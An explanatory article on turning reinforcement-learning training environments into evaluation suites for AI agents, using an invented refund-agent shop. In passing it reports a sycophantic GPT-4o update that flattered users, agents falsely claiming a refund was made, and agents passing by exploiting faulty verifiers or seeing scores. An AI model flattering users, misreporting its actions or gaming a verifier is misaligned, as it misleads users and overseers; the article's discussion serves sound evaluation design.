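# Using Reinforcement-Learning Environments as Repeatable Tests of AI Agents

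## What a reinforcement-learning environment is and why it can serve as a test

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions. A program called the agent acts in some world and receives a number that reflects how well it did. Over many attempts, a training algorithm changes the agent to raise this number. The environment is the world plus the rules that produce the number. Early environments were mostly mazes, balancing problems and video games. Many newer ones are web shops, code repositories and office software, because developers now want to train language models to work there.

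An AI agent, in the current sense, is a language model that does a job by calling a tool such as a database query, reading the result and choosing its next step, until the job is finished. Developers train these agents in environments. They also need to know how good the agents are, and whether a change to a prompt or a model made them better or worse. An environment already contains jobs and a program that scores how well an agent does them, so it makes sense to use it for testing as well as training.

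### The loop

*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) shows the basic cycle in a few lines of code. A `reset` command draws a starting state and returns a first observation. The agent chooses an action, and a `step` command applies it and returns a new observation, a reward, and a flag that shows whether the episode is over. If it isn't, the agent acts again. An Atari agent observes a screen and moves a joystick. A language-model agent observes text, such as a customer's message or the rows from a query, and its actions are messages and tool calls.

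Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, formally define an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function, an observation function that determines how much of the state the agent sees, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Partial observability matters for office work. A support agent, for example, sees the order it looks up but not the whole database or what the customer has left out. It therefore has to choose each action based on everything it has observed and done so far.

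An agent in Gym's setting aims to maximise the expected total reward per episode. In many agent tasks, the reward is zero at every step except the last, when a program awards 1 for success or 0 for failure. Without discounting, the expected total is then the probability that the agent succeeds. A training environment can work as a test because training raises the same quantity that a tester wants to estimate. Brockman and colleagues already defined an algorithm's "final performance" as its average reward per episode once learning is complete.

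### The parts, and where the model sits

Environments for language-model agents now include more components. NVIDIA's *Environments*, part of the NeMo Gym software documentation, lists a dataset, a state, a verifier and an agent harness.

The dataset is a collection of tasks. A task is one problem with a defined starting state and criteria for success, so it includes material the agent must not see, such as the expected answer. The state is whatever changes as the agent works, such as files, database rows, or the position on a game board. Every attempt starts from a clean copy of the starting state. Otherwise, a refund the agent issued in one attempt would still be in the database during the next, and nobody could tell which attempt had earned the score.

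The verifier is the program, model or rubric that scores an attempt, typically between 0 and 1. It may compare an answer with a known one, run a set of software tests, inspect the final state, or have another language model judge the record.

The agent harness is the software that turns a model into an agent. A language model only takes in and produces text, and it keeps nothing between calls. The harness calls the model repeatedly, runs its tool calls, manages its context and determines when the work is over. NVIDIA's scheme places the model outside the environment and the harness inside it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an Anthropic engineering guide from January 2026, instead treats the harness and the model together as what is evaluated. Anthropic's division is more useful for testing because changing the harness can change the score even when the tasks stay the same, just as changing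 the agent can. Under this division, the environment consists of the tasks, the tools, the resettable state and the verifier. Separate software, called the evaluation harness, starts the attempts, records them, applies the verifier and adds up the results.

Not everyone uses the words this way. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI, found that some use "environment" to mean a single software container with one task and others a collection of containers with many tasks. Prime Intellect, which builds open tools for training models, has changed its terms in *Environment Hub*, where it now uses "taskset" for the work "to evaluate or train on" and reserves "environment" for the control flow between agents.

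### A refund agent in a simulated shop

In an invented example, a retailer wants an agent that handles refund requests. Its developers build a simulated shop with an order database, a written refund policy and a simulated customer, played by a second language model that is given a short description of the customer's identity and goal. They write 40 task templates, each for one type of case, such as a late return or an order in which only some items qualify for a refund. They fill each template with ten different sets of names, products, dates and amounts, which gives 400 tasks. They train the agent on the 300 tasks from 30 of the templates and hold out the 100 tasks from the other 10 for testing.

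Here is one of the 100.

| Part of the task | Content |
|---|---|
| Date in the shop | 20 March |
| Customer | Dana Reyes, customer C-207, already logged in |
| Order in the database | O-5518, delivered 3 March, paid with the card ending 4417: one kettle (40 dollars), one pair of in-ear headphones (60 dollars); no refunds so far |
| Policy that applies | Refunds within 30 days of delivery, to the original card. In-ear headphones qualify only if unopened; the agent must ask. |
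| Opening request | The customer wants her money back for both items in O-5518 |
| Customer's private brief | The headphones are open. Admit this if asked. Press once for the full refund, then accept the answer. |
| Permitted tools | `get_order`, `search_policy`, `issue_refund`, `hand_to_human` |
| Required final state | Exactly one new refund: the kettle, 40 dollars, to the card ending 4417. Every other row in the database unchanged. |

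The shop environment is partially observable because the decisive fact, that the headphones are open, is not in the database, and the agent can learn it only by asking.

### One trial, from reset to score

A trial, usually called a "rollout" in training, is one independent attempt by an agent at one task. The steps below follow the order in Prime Intellect's *Environments*, the guide to the company's Verifiers library.

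The evaluation harness loads a fresh copy of the database, sets the date to 20 March and starts the simulated customer, who asks for both refunds. The agent harness passes the request to the model along with descriptions of the four tools. The model calls `get_order`, which lists the two items she bought. It then calls `search_policy`, reads the rule about headphones and asks the customer whether she has opened them. She says she has. The model calls `issue_refund` for the kettle, which adds a row to the database, and explains why the headphones don't qualify. The customer objects once, the agent still follows the policy, and the customer ends the conversation, which is a stop condition. Another would be a cap on the number of turns, in case the two models never finish.

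The verifier then compares the database with the required final state. The database shows one refund, for the right item and amount, to the right card, and no other changes, so the score is 1. The score would be 0 if the agent had also refunded the headphones, or if it had told the customer that her money was on its way without calling `issue_refund`. For this reason, Anthropic separates the transcript of a trial from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In addition to checking the final state, Anthropic's sketch of a refund task includes a language model that grades the agent's manner, a required identity check and a limit of ten turns. After scoring, the harness deletes the used copy of the database.

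Testing and training follow the same procedure up to this point and differ in how they use the score. Prime Intellect's library groups several trials of the same task for both purposes. Suppose that four trials of Dana Reyes's case score 1, 1, 0 and 1. A tester averages them to get a success rate of 75%, combines that with the results from the other 99 tasks and records the result, without changing the agent.

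A training algorithm turns the same four numbers into instructions for changing the model. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widespread method that Li and colleagues describe, each trial gets an "advantage", which measures how far it beat the other trials in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ)

Here rᵢ is the score of trial i, μ is the group's mean score, σ is its standard deviation, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With μ = 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.43, each successful trial gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the failed trial gets about −1.73. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in the three successful trials more likely and those in the failed trial less likely.

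The same shop can be used for both training and testing, but the best tasks for each may differ. If all four trials succeed, or all four fail, the formula gives every trial an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and one suggested that a lab might discard a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. A tester has good reason to keep that task. Anthropic recommends that regression tests, which check that an agent can still do what it used to do, have pass rates close to 100%, because any fall is then a sign that something has broken.

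### From Atari games to support desks

Reinforcement-learning environments were used for both training and testing before language-model agents existed. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, wrapped an emulator of the Atari 2600, a games console from 1977, so that a learning program could play its games through a common interface. The wrapper used each game's score as the reward and detected when the game had ended. Programs trained on the games, which were also meant from the start as a testbed for comparing methods.

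Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and kept 50 others, picked at random from a list of 123, for the final evaluation. On each game the agent learned for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 more with learning switched off, and only those 500 counted. They repeated this procedure 30 times per game and averaged the results. One of their methods, DISCO, did reasonably well on the five tuning games but far worse on the other 50, the kind of gap that held-out games are meant to reveal. These games were held out only from the designers' tuning. The agent still practised on each one before its score counted, whereas the refund agent never trains on its 100 test tasks.

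The Atari scores also had oddities. In Tennis and a couple of other games, the best simple strategy was to do nothing, because an agent that doesn't play never loses a point. The interface also needed an optional time limit, partly because a game of Tennis can continue forever if the agent never serves.

Four years later, Gym put Atari games, board games and simulated robots behind the same interface and added public scoreboards. Brockman and colleagues gave each environment a version number and promised to raise it with every change, because results from before and after a change would not be comparable. They acknowledged that Gym had no hidden test set, so users could tune an algorithm to the same problems on which they reported results. They therefore asked users to publish their code and a write-up so that others could judge whether they had done this.

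Researchers who used the same environments did not always evaluate agents the same way. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) reviewed the different evaluation methods used on the same games and recommended common practice. In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) still named the lack of standard implementations as an obstacle to research.

The move to language-model agents changed what is inside the environment more than it changed the idea. The timeline in *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists a simulated online shop (WebShop) in 2022, followed by realistic websites (WebArena) and real software-repair jobs (SWE-bench) in 2023. The paper compares standard environments to the control variables of an experiment, because when the environment is held fixed, a difference in scores can be attributed to the agent. Hugging Face's *Environments*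 catalogue now lists the Atari games alongside newer environments for coding, terminal work and chat.

Tests can also be used for training. τ²-bench is a benchmark of customer-service cases, similar to the refund shop, in which one model plays the customer. inclusionAI's *Tau2 RL* shows developers how to run a τ²-bench task and use the final score as a training reward. The script needs only a short loop and a final call to get the score.

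### "Basically the same thing"

Several companies that build this software design it for both training and evaluation. Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025) announced a public registry where people can share environments, publish evaluation reports and train models. In the registry's documentation, Prime Intellect states that "RL environments and agent evals [evaluations] are basically the same thing", since both consist of a dataset, a harness and scoring rules, and regrets that most open-source projects keep them apart. NVIDIA describes using the scores from one verifier as benchmark metrics in evaluation and as the reward signal in training. Nous Research's *Environments, Benchmarks & Data Generation* documents a single framework for all of these uses. In 2026 Prime Intellect offered 23 collections with about 365,000 tasks in total, all "ready for evals and RL training".

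Teams have a strong financial reason to want training environments to work as tests. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, so 400 refund tasks written by hand would cost between $80,000 and $800,000. A high-quality replica of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000 before anyone writes a task for it. Most of the demand is for training. An employee of one environment startup guessed that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. A team that wants to test its agent may well find that the closest thing available is an environment built for training.

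The claim is right as a description of the software, since the refund trial above would run identically in either use. But not every environment is already a benchmark, as the companies' own tools show. NVIDIA lists more than 100 environments and marks only some of them as having a benchmark configuration, with a fixed set of test tasks and a script that prepares it. In Prime Intellect's library, if nobody supplies separate test tasks, an evaluation uses the training tasks and still produces a score.

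Errors also do more harm in a test than in training. A faulty verifier in one of the 300 training tasks wastes some computing time and may teach the model a bad habit. The same fault in one of the 100 test tasks can throw the reported result off by a percentage point, and the differences that developers care about are often only a few points.

Suppose the refund agent passes 78 of its 100 test tasks on Monday and, after a change to its prompt, 83 on Thursday. To conclude that the change helped, the developers need reason to believe that the tasks require skill at handling refunds, that a score of 1 means a correct refund, that the shop was the same on both days, that the five-task difference is not just luck, and that the agent had not already seen the answers. The environment as built for training supplies the two scores, but the developers must add to it before the difference between them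 counts as a measurement.

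## How a fixed suite compares with ad hoc testing

Without doing any of that work, the refund agent's developers could open the simulated shop on Thursday, play difficult customers for half an hour, and decide from the agent's replies whether the new prompt is an improvement. Many teams start this way, and some never do anything else. An evaluation suite is a fixed, versioned set of tasks that a team runs under stated conditions to measure an agent. Building one makes sense only if the developers learn something from it that they wouldn't learn from half an hour of ad hoc testing.

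### Testing without a suite

*Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) uses "ad hoc testing" to mean checks that nobody plans or documents. A developer changes something or sees the software behave oddly, then improvises a few inputs without recording steps that anyone could repeat. In 99 reports by students who had built apps around language models for a university course, this was the second most common approach, after exploratory testing, which is also manual but follows goals that the testers set in advance. Fewer teams worked through cases they had written beforehand. The students had just had lessons in testing and were graded on it, so working developers may well be less orderly.

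Developers who test agents ad hoc type in prompts and read the answers, use the agent in their own work ("dogfooding"), spot-check a few real conversations, or release a change and wait for complaints. People often call the first method a "vibe check". *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes it as writing personal prompts and judging the responses by personal, subjective criteria. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Twelve of them began their evaluations with vibe checks, but only three could explain with any clarity what they did in one.

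### Coverage, repeatability and regressions

A person testing by hand tries whatever comes to mind, usually the case they have just been working on. If the refund developers changed the prompt to make the agent firmer about late returns, they will try late returns. The suite's 100 tasks cover ten kinds of case every time, including those the developers aren't thinking about that day, but only cases the suite's designers thought of.

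Manual tests are also hard to repeat. The tester words the request a little differently each time, and a colleague may be stricter about what counts as a good answer. If the agent seems worse after a prompt change, the cause could be the new prompt or a different tester. In a suite, the opening request, the database and the criteria for success stay the same. This removes the variation caused by the tester, although the model's answers and the simulated customer's replies still vary from trial to trial.

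A regression is a change for the worse in something that used to work. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends support tickets to the right department. On Monday it routes 93% of them correctly. By Wednesday the provider has updated the underlying model without notice, the rate has dropped to 71%, and the team finds out only when customers complain. The numbers are illustrative, but the situation is realistic for anyone who uses a provider's model. Nobody on the team has changed anything, so nobody has a reason to test the agent by hand, but a suite scheduled to run every night would test it anyway.

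Smaller regressions are hard to see even for someone who is looking. Suppose the refund agent's true success rate falls from 90% to 80%, so that it mishandles twice as many customers as before. A developer tries the new version ten times. The chance of nine or ten successes is

10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.38

So about 38% of the time, the developer sees the nine or more successes they would expect from an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, and releases the change. The opposite mistake is also common, because ten tries of the old version, which is fine, produce eight or fewer successes about 26% of the time.

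Now suppose the team runs 500 trials of each version, for instance five at each of the 100 test tasks, and that the trials are independent. The standard error of the difference measures how far chance typically moves the observed gap away from the true one. Here it is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. The ten-point drop is about 4.5 standard errors, far more than luck would plausibly produce. With ten trials of each version, the standard error is about 16 points, and the same drop is lost in the noise.

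Running those trials by hand is impractical because 500 five-minute conversations take about 42 hours, a full working week, for each version. Manual testing needs no setup, but the team has to repeat all the work after every change. With a suite, most of the work comes at the start, though each run still uses computing time and somebody has to maintain the tasks. The refund team has already done much of the initial work, since it built the shop and wrote the tasks for training.

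The difference matters most when a new model comes out, because replacing the model can change the agent's behaviour in every kind of case. According to Anthropic, teams without evaluations then face weeks of testing, while teams with them can find the model's strengths, adjust their prompts and upgrade in days. Anthropic offers no measurements for this, and it sells models, so it benefits when customers upgrade quickly. The claim is still plausible, because someone testing by hand would have to recheck everything the agent does, and a suite already lists what to check.

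### What teams do in practice

Many teams with working agents have no such suite. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews and an online survey conducted between April and November 2025. The interviews covered 20 teams whose agents already served real users, 14 in full production and six in pilots. The survey had 47 optional questions and drew 306 valid responses, and the main results are based on the 86 that described a system in production or a pilot.

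Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 evaluated their agents without a benchmark set (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs). They relied on user feedback, live monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. The other five teams built their own benchmark sets. One started from scratch with answers from experts, and four reused material they already had, such as logs, test cases and support tickets.

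The survey's best-known figure is that 74% rely on human checking, but only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods, so 74% is 23 people. They could choose more than one method, and 52% chose a language model as judge, while 42% chose rule-based checks. The abstract's claim that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation" is therefore stronger than the question supports. In the interviews, human checking also included experts approving an agent's suggestions during live use, which protects customers but doesn't show whether one version of the agent is better than another.

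Pan and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark sets are rare. Regulated fields have little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. One company supplies each client with different tools and local dialogue, so no single set of tasks would fit them all. Results can also be hard to verify, because a mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may be discovered only later, through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. Coding agents' results are easier to verify because developers can compile the code and run its tests.

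None of these obstacles is serious for the refund agent, because the retailer owns its order data, applies one policy and can check in the database whether a refund is correct. The 75% figure is therefore better evidence of how hard suites are to build in some businesses than of whether they are useful. Pan and colleagues didn't compare the later failures of teams with and without benchmark sets, so their study can't settle whether suites are useful.

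Their sample also came largely through professional networks, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. In a larger survey, LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, which had 1,340 responses in late 2025, 52.4% said their organisation ran offline evaluations on test sets, about twice the share in the interviews. LangChain sells evaluation software, which may have attracted respondents who already cared about the subject, and a "test set" can be much less than a curated benchmark. Even in this survey, 29.5% did no evaluation at all, while 89% had some way of observing what their agents did. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that agents' code repositories contained mostly conventional regression tests, with much less systematic testing of how an agent uses tools over several steps.

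### The case for informal testing

Early in a project, ten manual tries may be enough, because the first changes to an agent often have effects large enough to show up in a small sample. Suppose a new prompt raises the refund agent's success rate from 40% to 80%. With the old prompt, the agent would succeed at least eight times in only about 1% of ten-try samples, so a developer who sees eight successes can be fairly confident that the agent has improved. The product may also change so quickly at this stage that last week's tasks no longer apply.

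Practitioners disagree about how long ad hoc testing should last. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), Google engineers who work on coding agents, see no sense in running evaluations until the agent is good enough for its developers to use on its own code. They place evaluations in a second phase, when the main job is to make sure that a new prompt or model hasn't made the agent worse overall. Anthropic advises teams to start earlier, because product requirements turn naturally into tasks at the beginning, whereas later the team has to work out the success criteria from a live system. Writing a task can also reveal that two engineers who read the same specification expect different behaviour in an unusual case.

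This disagreement probably comes partly from the kind of agent. Programmers who build a coding agent are also its typical users, so their own work gives them hours of realistic testing each day. The refund team's developers don't routinely request refunds, so dogfooding mostly means pretending to be customers, and it makes sense for them to write tasks sooner.

A more lasting advantage of informal testing is that people can notice problems they weren't looking for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations had generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the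 favourable results, released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. None of its release evaluations measured sycophancy, so running them on more examples wouldn't have helped. OpenAI concluded that spot checks should count for more in its decisions. However, the testers hadn't diagnosed the problem either, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

A year later, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints, from March and April 2026, to three separate changes. Neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' own use of the product reproduced the problems at first. One was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Code reviews, automated tests and employees' use all failed to catch it.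 A typical suite would probably miss it too, because trials start afresh and run without a break, so no session sits idle for that long. An internal experiment and an unrelated display change had also made the bug harder for employees to reproduce.

Another change added a line to the prompt that limited the length of the agent's messages. The line passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. No one would reliably notice a 3% drop by trying prompts by hand. Users noticed that Claude Code had got worse, but it took a suite to show that this line was part of the reason.

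A suite can therefore give false confidence when its tasks don't match real use. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports an August 2026 survey of 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members. Among those whose organisations evaluated agents before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or language-model feature pass internal testing and then fail in front of a customer within the past year. The respondents selected themselves, a single failure was enough to count, and the figure leaves out the failures that testing caught. Still, the result is a good reason not to release an agent just because it passed.

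A mismatch can also hide an improvement. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by the model Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic, Qodo's tests were coding problems to be solved in a single attempt, but the model's gains were on longer, more complex work. Qodo had to build a new evaluation to see those gains.

### Turning checks and complaints into tasks

Teams can start with a small suite rather than hundreds of tasks. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. It recommends starting with what developers already check by hand before a release, then adding failures from the bug tracker and support queue, prioritized by how much they hurt users. Mullen and Gunderman start smaller still, with one recent mistake and one test for it. With one trial at each of 50 tasks, a drop in the pass rate from 90% to 80% is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the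 team will often miss it. The suite can still catch the large changes that are common early on, and the team can add tasks over time.

Suppose a customer of the real shop paid for a coat partly with a gift card and partly with a bank card, and the agent refunded everything to the bank card. The developers reproduce the complaint in the simulated shop. They add an order with two payments to the database, write a short brief for the simulated customer, and define the required final state as two refunds, each for the right amount and to the right card. They run the current agent, which should fail, then fix the prompt and run it again. The case stays in the suite as a permanent task, so if someone accidentally undoes the fix six months later, the next run is likely to show it.

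Some of the teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed turned vibe checks into tests in a similar way. One participant listed what they liked and disliked in the output and turned the list into explicit criteria. Another used early vibe checks to decide what to look for, then generated a larger batch of responses under different settings for users to rate. The researchers regard vibe checks as a necessary response to unpredictable models rather than bad practice, and argue for making the checks more systematic instead of replacing them.

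Their interviews also show why a specific task is more useful than a general score. Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5 for "groundedness" (how well answers rest on the source documents), and the only answer was to watch for trends. A failed gift-card task is much easier to act on, because developers can read the record of the trial and see where the agent went wrong.

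Tasks taken from complaints distort the overall score because they over-represent whatever the agent used to get wrong. A 70% pass rate on them doesn't mean that 70% of real customers get the right refund. The score is useful for comparing two versions of the agent, but to estimate how well the agent serves customers in general, the team would need a representative sample of real requests. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes a suite whose tasks come not from complaints but from real sessions in which the company's own engineers used its coding tool.

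Anthropic separates regression suites, which an agent should pass almost every time, from capability suites, whose tasks are still hard for it. The pass rate on a capability suite should start low and leave room for improvement. Once the agent passes a capability task almost every time, the task can move to the regression suite. Descript, which makes video-editing software, runs separate suites for quality and for regressions.

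The refund team's 100 tasks mix the two, so a single total can be misleading. The rise from 78 passes to 83 could mean that the agent gained five tasks and lost none, or that it gained eight difficult ones, such as orders in which only some items qualify, and lost three simple ones that it had always passed. The second result might be a reason to delay the release, because most customers probably bring simple cases. The team will see the three losses if it reports the two groups separately.

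### What live use adds

After release, the team can also learn from production monitoring, which tracks what the agent does in live use, including its errors, its costs and how often it hands a case to a human. Monitoring reveals customer requests that nobody included in the simulated shop. However, a live conversation has no required final state, so the monitoring software can count refunds but cannot check which were correct. It also detects problems only after they have reached customers.

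An A/B test provides a fair comparison under real conditions. The retailer could randomly send half its customers to Monday's agent and half to Thursday's, then compare complaints and repeat contacts. Because the split is random, a busy weekend or a faulty batch of kettles affects both groups alike. Anthropic notes that such a test can take days or weeks to reach a clear result, and that it covers only changes the team is willing to release to customers.

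The choice of what to measure matters as much in an A/B test as in a suite. If the retailer compares customer satisfaction, an agent that refunds every pair of opened headphones may well win. Similarly, OpenAI's flattering update did well in its A/B test because users' approval was part of what the test measured. The refund suite would give the overgenerous agent a lower score because its verifier checks whether the agent followed the policy rather than whether the customer was satisfied.

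Reading transcripts is slow, and different readers notice different things, but it is often the only way to find out why a metric changed. A rise in cases handed to humans could mean that the agent has become too cautious or that customers are asking about something new. Anthropic recommends reading a sample every week. Since the Claude Code complaints, it also plans a broader suite, a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the agent less capable. Problems the suite misses should then reach fewer users before someone notices them.

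## Turning a training environment into an evaluation suite

The refund team already has a simulated shop, a verifier and 100 held-out tasks, so it could produce a score right away. That score would depend on settings chosen for training, such as how long a conversation may run and what happens to a trial that crashes. Converting the environment mostly means finding those settings, choosing them again for testing, and recording them so that every run uses the same ones.

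The team can borrow part of the procedure from Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers (isolated packages of software with their own files). Harbor comes from the group behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its *Core Concepts* and accompanying guides show contributors how to port an existing benchmark in nine steps, and much of the advice also applies to training environments.

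### The claim and the tasks

The team first writes down the claim that the score should support, such as "The agent we plan to deploy correctly settles this share of refund requests of these ten kinds." Because this claim is about the agent to be deployed, the test must use the production prompt, tools and harness. The claim covers only those ten kinds of refund request, so the score cannot support claims about exchanges or lost parcels. To claim that one model is better than another at customer service, the team would need to use the same harness for both models and test them on a much wider range of tasks.

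The developers then take the ten held-out templates and keep every task that works, whatever the current agent scores on it. In training, the shop could generate new names, dates and amounts each time it started a case, because variety helps the model learn. To keep the test tasks from changing, the developers run the generator once and save the 100 results as files. Harbor's dataset manifests list each task with a digest, a string computed from the task's files that changes if any file changes, so nobody can edit Dana Reyes's case unnoticed. Broken tasks that nobody can reliably fix stay out of the dataset, and Harbor asks contributors to document each exclusion.

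### Harness, limits and feedback

Next, the team holds the agent harness and tools constant across runs. Harbor's checklist for comparable runs covers the agent's version, the model's exact dated name, the installation script, the launch command, the system prompt, the tool list, the temperature (which controls how random the model's output is) and the limits on tokens, turns and time. If a user picks an agent from one public registry without giving a version, Harbor fetches the latest, so the same command can run different versions of the agent in March and June.

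Limits need particular care because the defaults vary widely. Terminus-2, Harbor's reference agent, allows a million turns unless the user sets a lower number, while the sample script in Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* stops a training attempt after 25 rounds of tool calls. The refund team should copy the production limits if there are any. If there aren't, it can run the suite once with generous limits and check how many turns the successful trials take. If the longest takes 14, a cap of 20 leaves some room. A cap of 10 might be sensible in training to save compute, but in the evaluation it would fail the agent on long cases that it handles correctly. The machine's processor and memory limits also matter and have to stay constant, like the other test conditions.

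The agent also mustn't see its score before the trial is over, because no real customer will tell it whether its refund matched the hidden answer. In Gym's loop, every step returns a reward, and a harness written for training may pass that reward to the agent along with the observation. In Dana Reyes's case, the agent would refund the kettle, see a reward of 1, and know that it should refuse to refund the headphones however hard she pressed, even if it had never read the policy. Letting the agent retry after seeing its score is worse still. If each try has an independent 50% chance of success, an agent with three tries passes 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time.

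### A reference solution and an agent that does nothing

Before any real agent runs, the team checks the suite with two scripts. The first carries out the reference solution to each task, which in Dana's case means asking about the headphones and refunding only the kettle. Harbor requires reference solutions to earn full reward on every task. If one falls short, the solution may be wrong, the conversion may contain a mistake, or the environment may not work, for instance because a container won't build.

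Many training environments have no reference solutions, because the training algorithm needs only a score. Harbor usually asks contributors to write the missing ones with AI help, and suggests reusing solutions from agents' successful trials. Reusing solutions saves work, but someone has to read them, because an agent may have passed by exploiting a faulty verifier.

The other script makes no tool calls, says nothing useful and lets the conversation end. The team needs both scripts because a verifier that always returned 1 would pass the reference check. The idle script should score 0, but in the refund suite it passes ten of the 100 tasks. One of the ten templates covers requests in which nothing qualifies for a refund, so the required final state is an unchanged database. An agent that ignores the customer passes all ten of that template's tasks, much as the Atari programs did well at Tennis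 by never serving. The developers therefore also require the agent in those tasks to tell the customer that it is refusing the refund. After this change, the idle script scores 0 out of 100.

### Transcripts and the results record

For every trial, the evaluation harness should save all messages, tool calls and tool results, the final state of the database and the verifier's output. Without these records, the team can't find out why a task failed or correct a scoring mistake later. Harbor can "regrade" finished trials by running a new verifier on the saved files, without running the agent again. If the refund team finds in May that its verifier mishandled gift cards, it can correct March's scores this way, provided it saved the files the new verifier needs. Harbor won't regrade a trial if those files are missing.

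The team then gives the suite a version number and publishes it with a record of the run. For an internal suite, publishing may just mean releasing it where colleagues can find and rerun it. This is the record for Thursday's agent, with invented values.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Share of refund requests, of the ten kinds tested, that the deployed agent settles correctly |
| Suite | refund-suite 1.0: 100 tasks from 10 held-out templates; digest of the task files |
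| Agent | Production harness 2.4.1, prompt revision 58, exact dated model name, temperature as in production |
| Tools | `get_order`, `search_policy`, `issue_refund`, `hand_to_human` |
| Simulated customer | Exact dated model name, prompt revision 6 |
| Limits per trial | 20 turns, 50,000 tokens, 10 minutes |
| Verifier | Version 1.0, run once after the conversation ends; the agent sees no score |
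| Checks | Reference solutions 100/100; do-nothing agent 0/100 |
| Trials | One per task |
| Outcome | 83 passed, 15 failed, 2 reached the turn limit (scored as failures) |
| Reruns | 1, because the shop's database did not start |
| Transcripts | All 101, including the aborted trial |

The simulated customer has its own line because it is also a language model. If its provider updates it, the customers it plays may become more patient or forthcoming, which may change the agent's score even if the agent is the same. A record should also include the result of each task, because the total score can hide losses on individual tasks.

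### How training settings bias a score

A training pipeline has good reasons to choose and score its tasks in ways that would distort a test. It may, for example, favour tasks of middling difficulty, which give Group Relative Policy Optimization the most to learn from. Suppose that the refund suite contains 60 easy tasks that the agent passes 95% of the time, 25 that it passes half the time, and 15 hard ones that it passes 5% of the time. Its true average is 70%. Now suppose somebody runs each task four times and keeps only those with mixed results. A task with pass rate p survives this filter with probability

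1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

which is about 19% for the easy and hard tasks and 88% for the middling ones. About 36 tasks remain, and the agent's true average on them is only about 60%. The filter also removes some 49 of the 60 easy tasks, which the team needs as regression tests. If the team filters again for each new agent, the score will stay near the middle however much the agents improve.

A test made of hard or medium-difficulty tasks is legitimate if the claim is about hard cases. The team should then describe how it chose the tasks and use the same ones for every agent it compares.

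Shaped rewards can also give a higher score to an agent that completes fewer tasks. A shaped reward gives partial credit for steps towards the goal, so that a model can learn even if it never reaches the goal. In the verifiers library, as Prime Intellect describes it, a trial's reward is the weighted sum of any number of scoring functions. Suppose the refund environment gives 0.2 for looking up the order, 0.2 for searching the policy and 0.6 for the correct final state. One agent always does both look-ups and gets half the refunds right, for an average of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. Another always looks up the order, searches the policy half the time and gets 60% of the refunds right, but averages only 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.66.

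Fixing this takes a few lines of code. In the library, developers can set a function's weight to zero to remove it from the score but keep it in the results. The refund team gives the final state a weight of 1 and the look-ups a weight of 0, and can still see how often the agent consulted the policy. The team should also remove any function that scores a trial relative to the others in its group. One such function in Prime Intellect's guide adds a bonus for a response that no other attempt has given. That may encourage useful variety in training, but in a test it would make a trial's score depend on other trials.

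Crashes can distort a score even more. A training run can discard crashed attempts and carry on, losing some computing time, but a test that discards them can make a worse agent look better. Suppose Monday's agent passed 78 of the 100 tasks without any crashes. A new version passes 74, fails 10 and crashes on 16 because long conversations overfill the model's context. If the harness drops the crashed trials, the new version scores 74 out of 84, or 88%, which is ten points higher than Monday's agent even though it passed four fewer tasks. Rerunning each crashed trial until it finishes would inflate the score in much the same way, because it also hides the chance of a crash.

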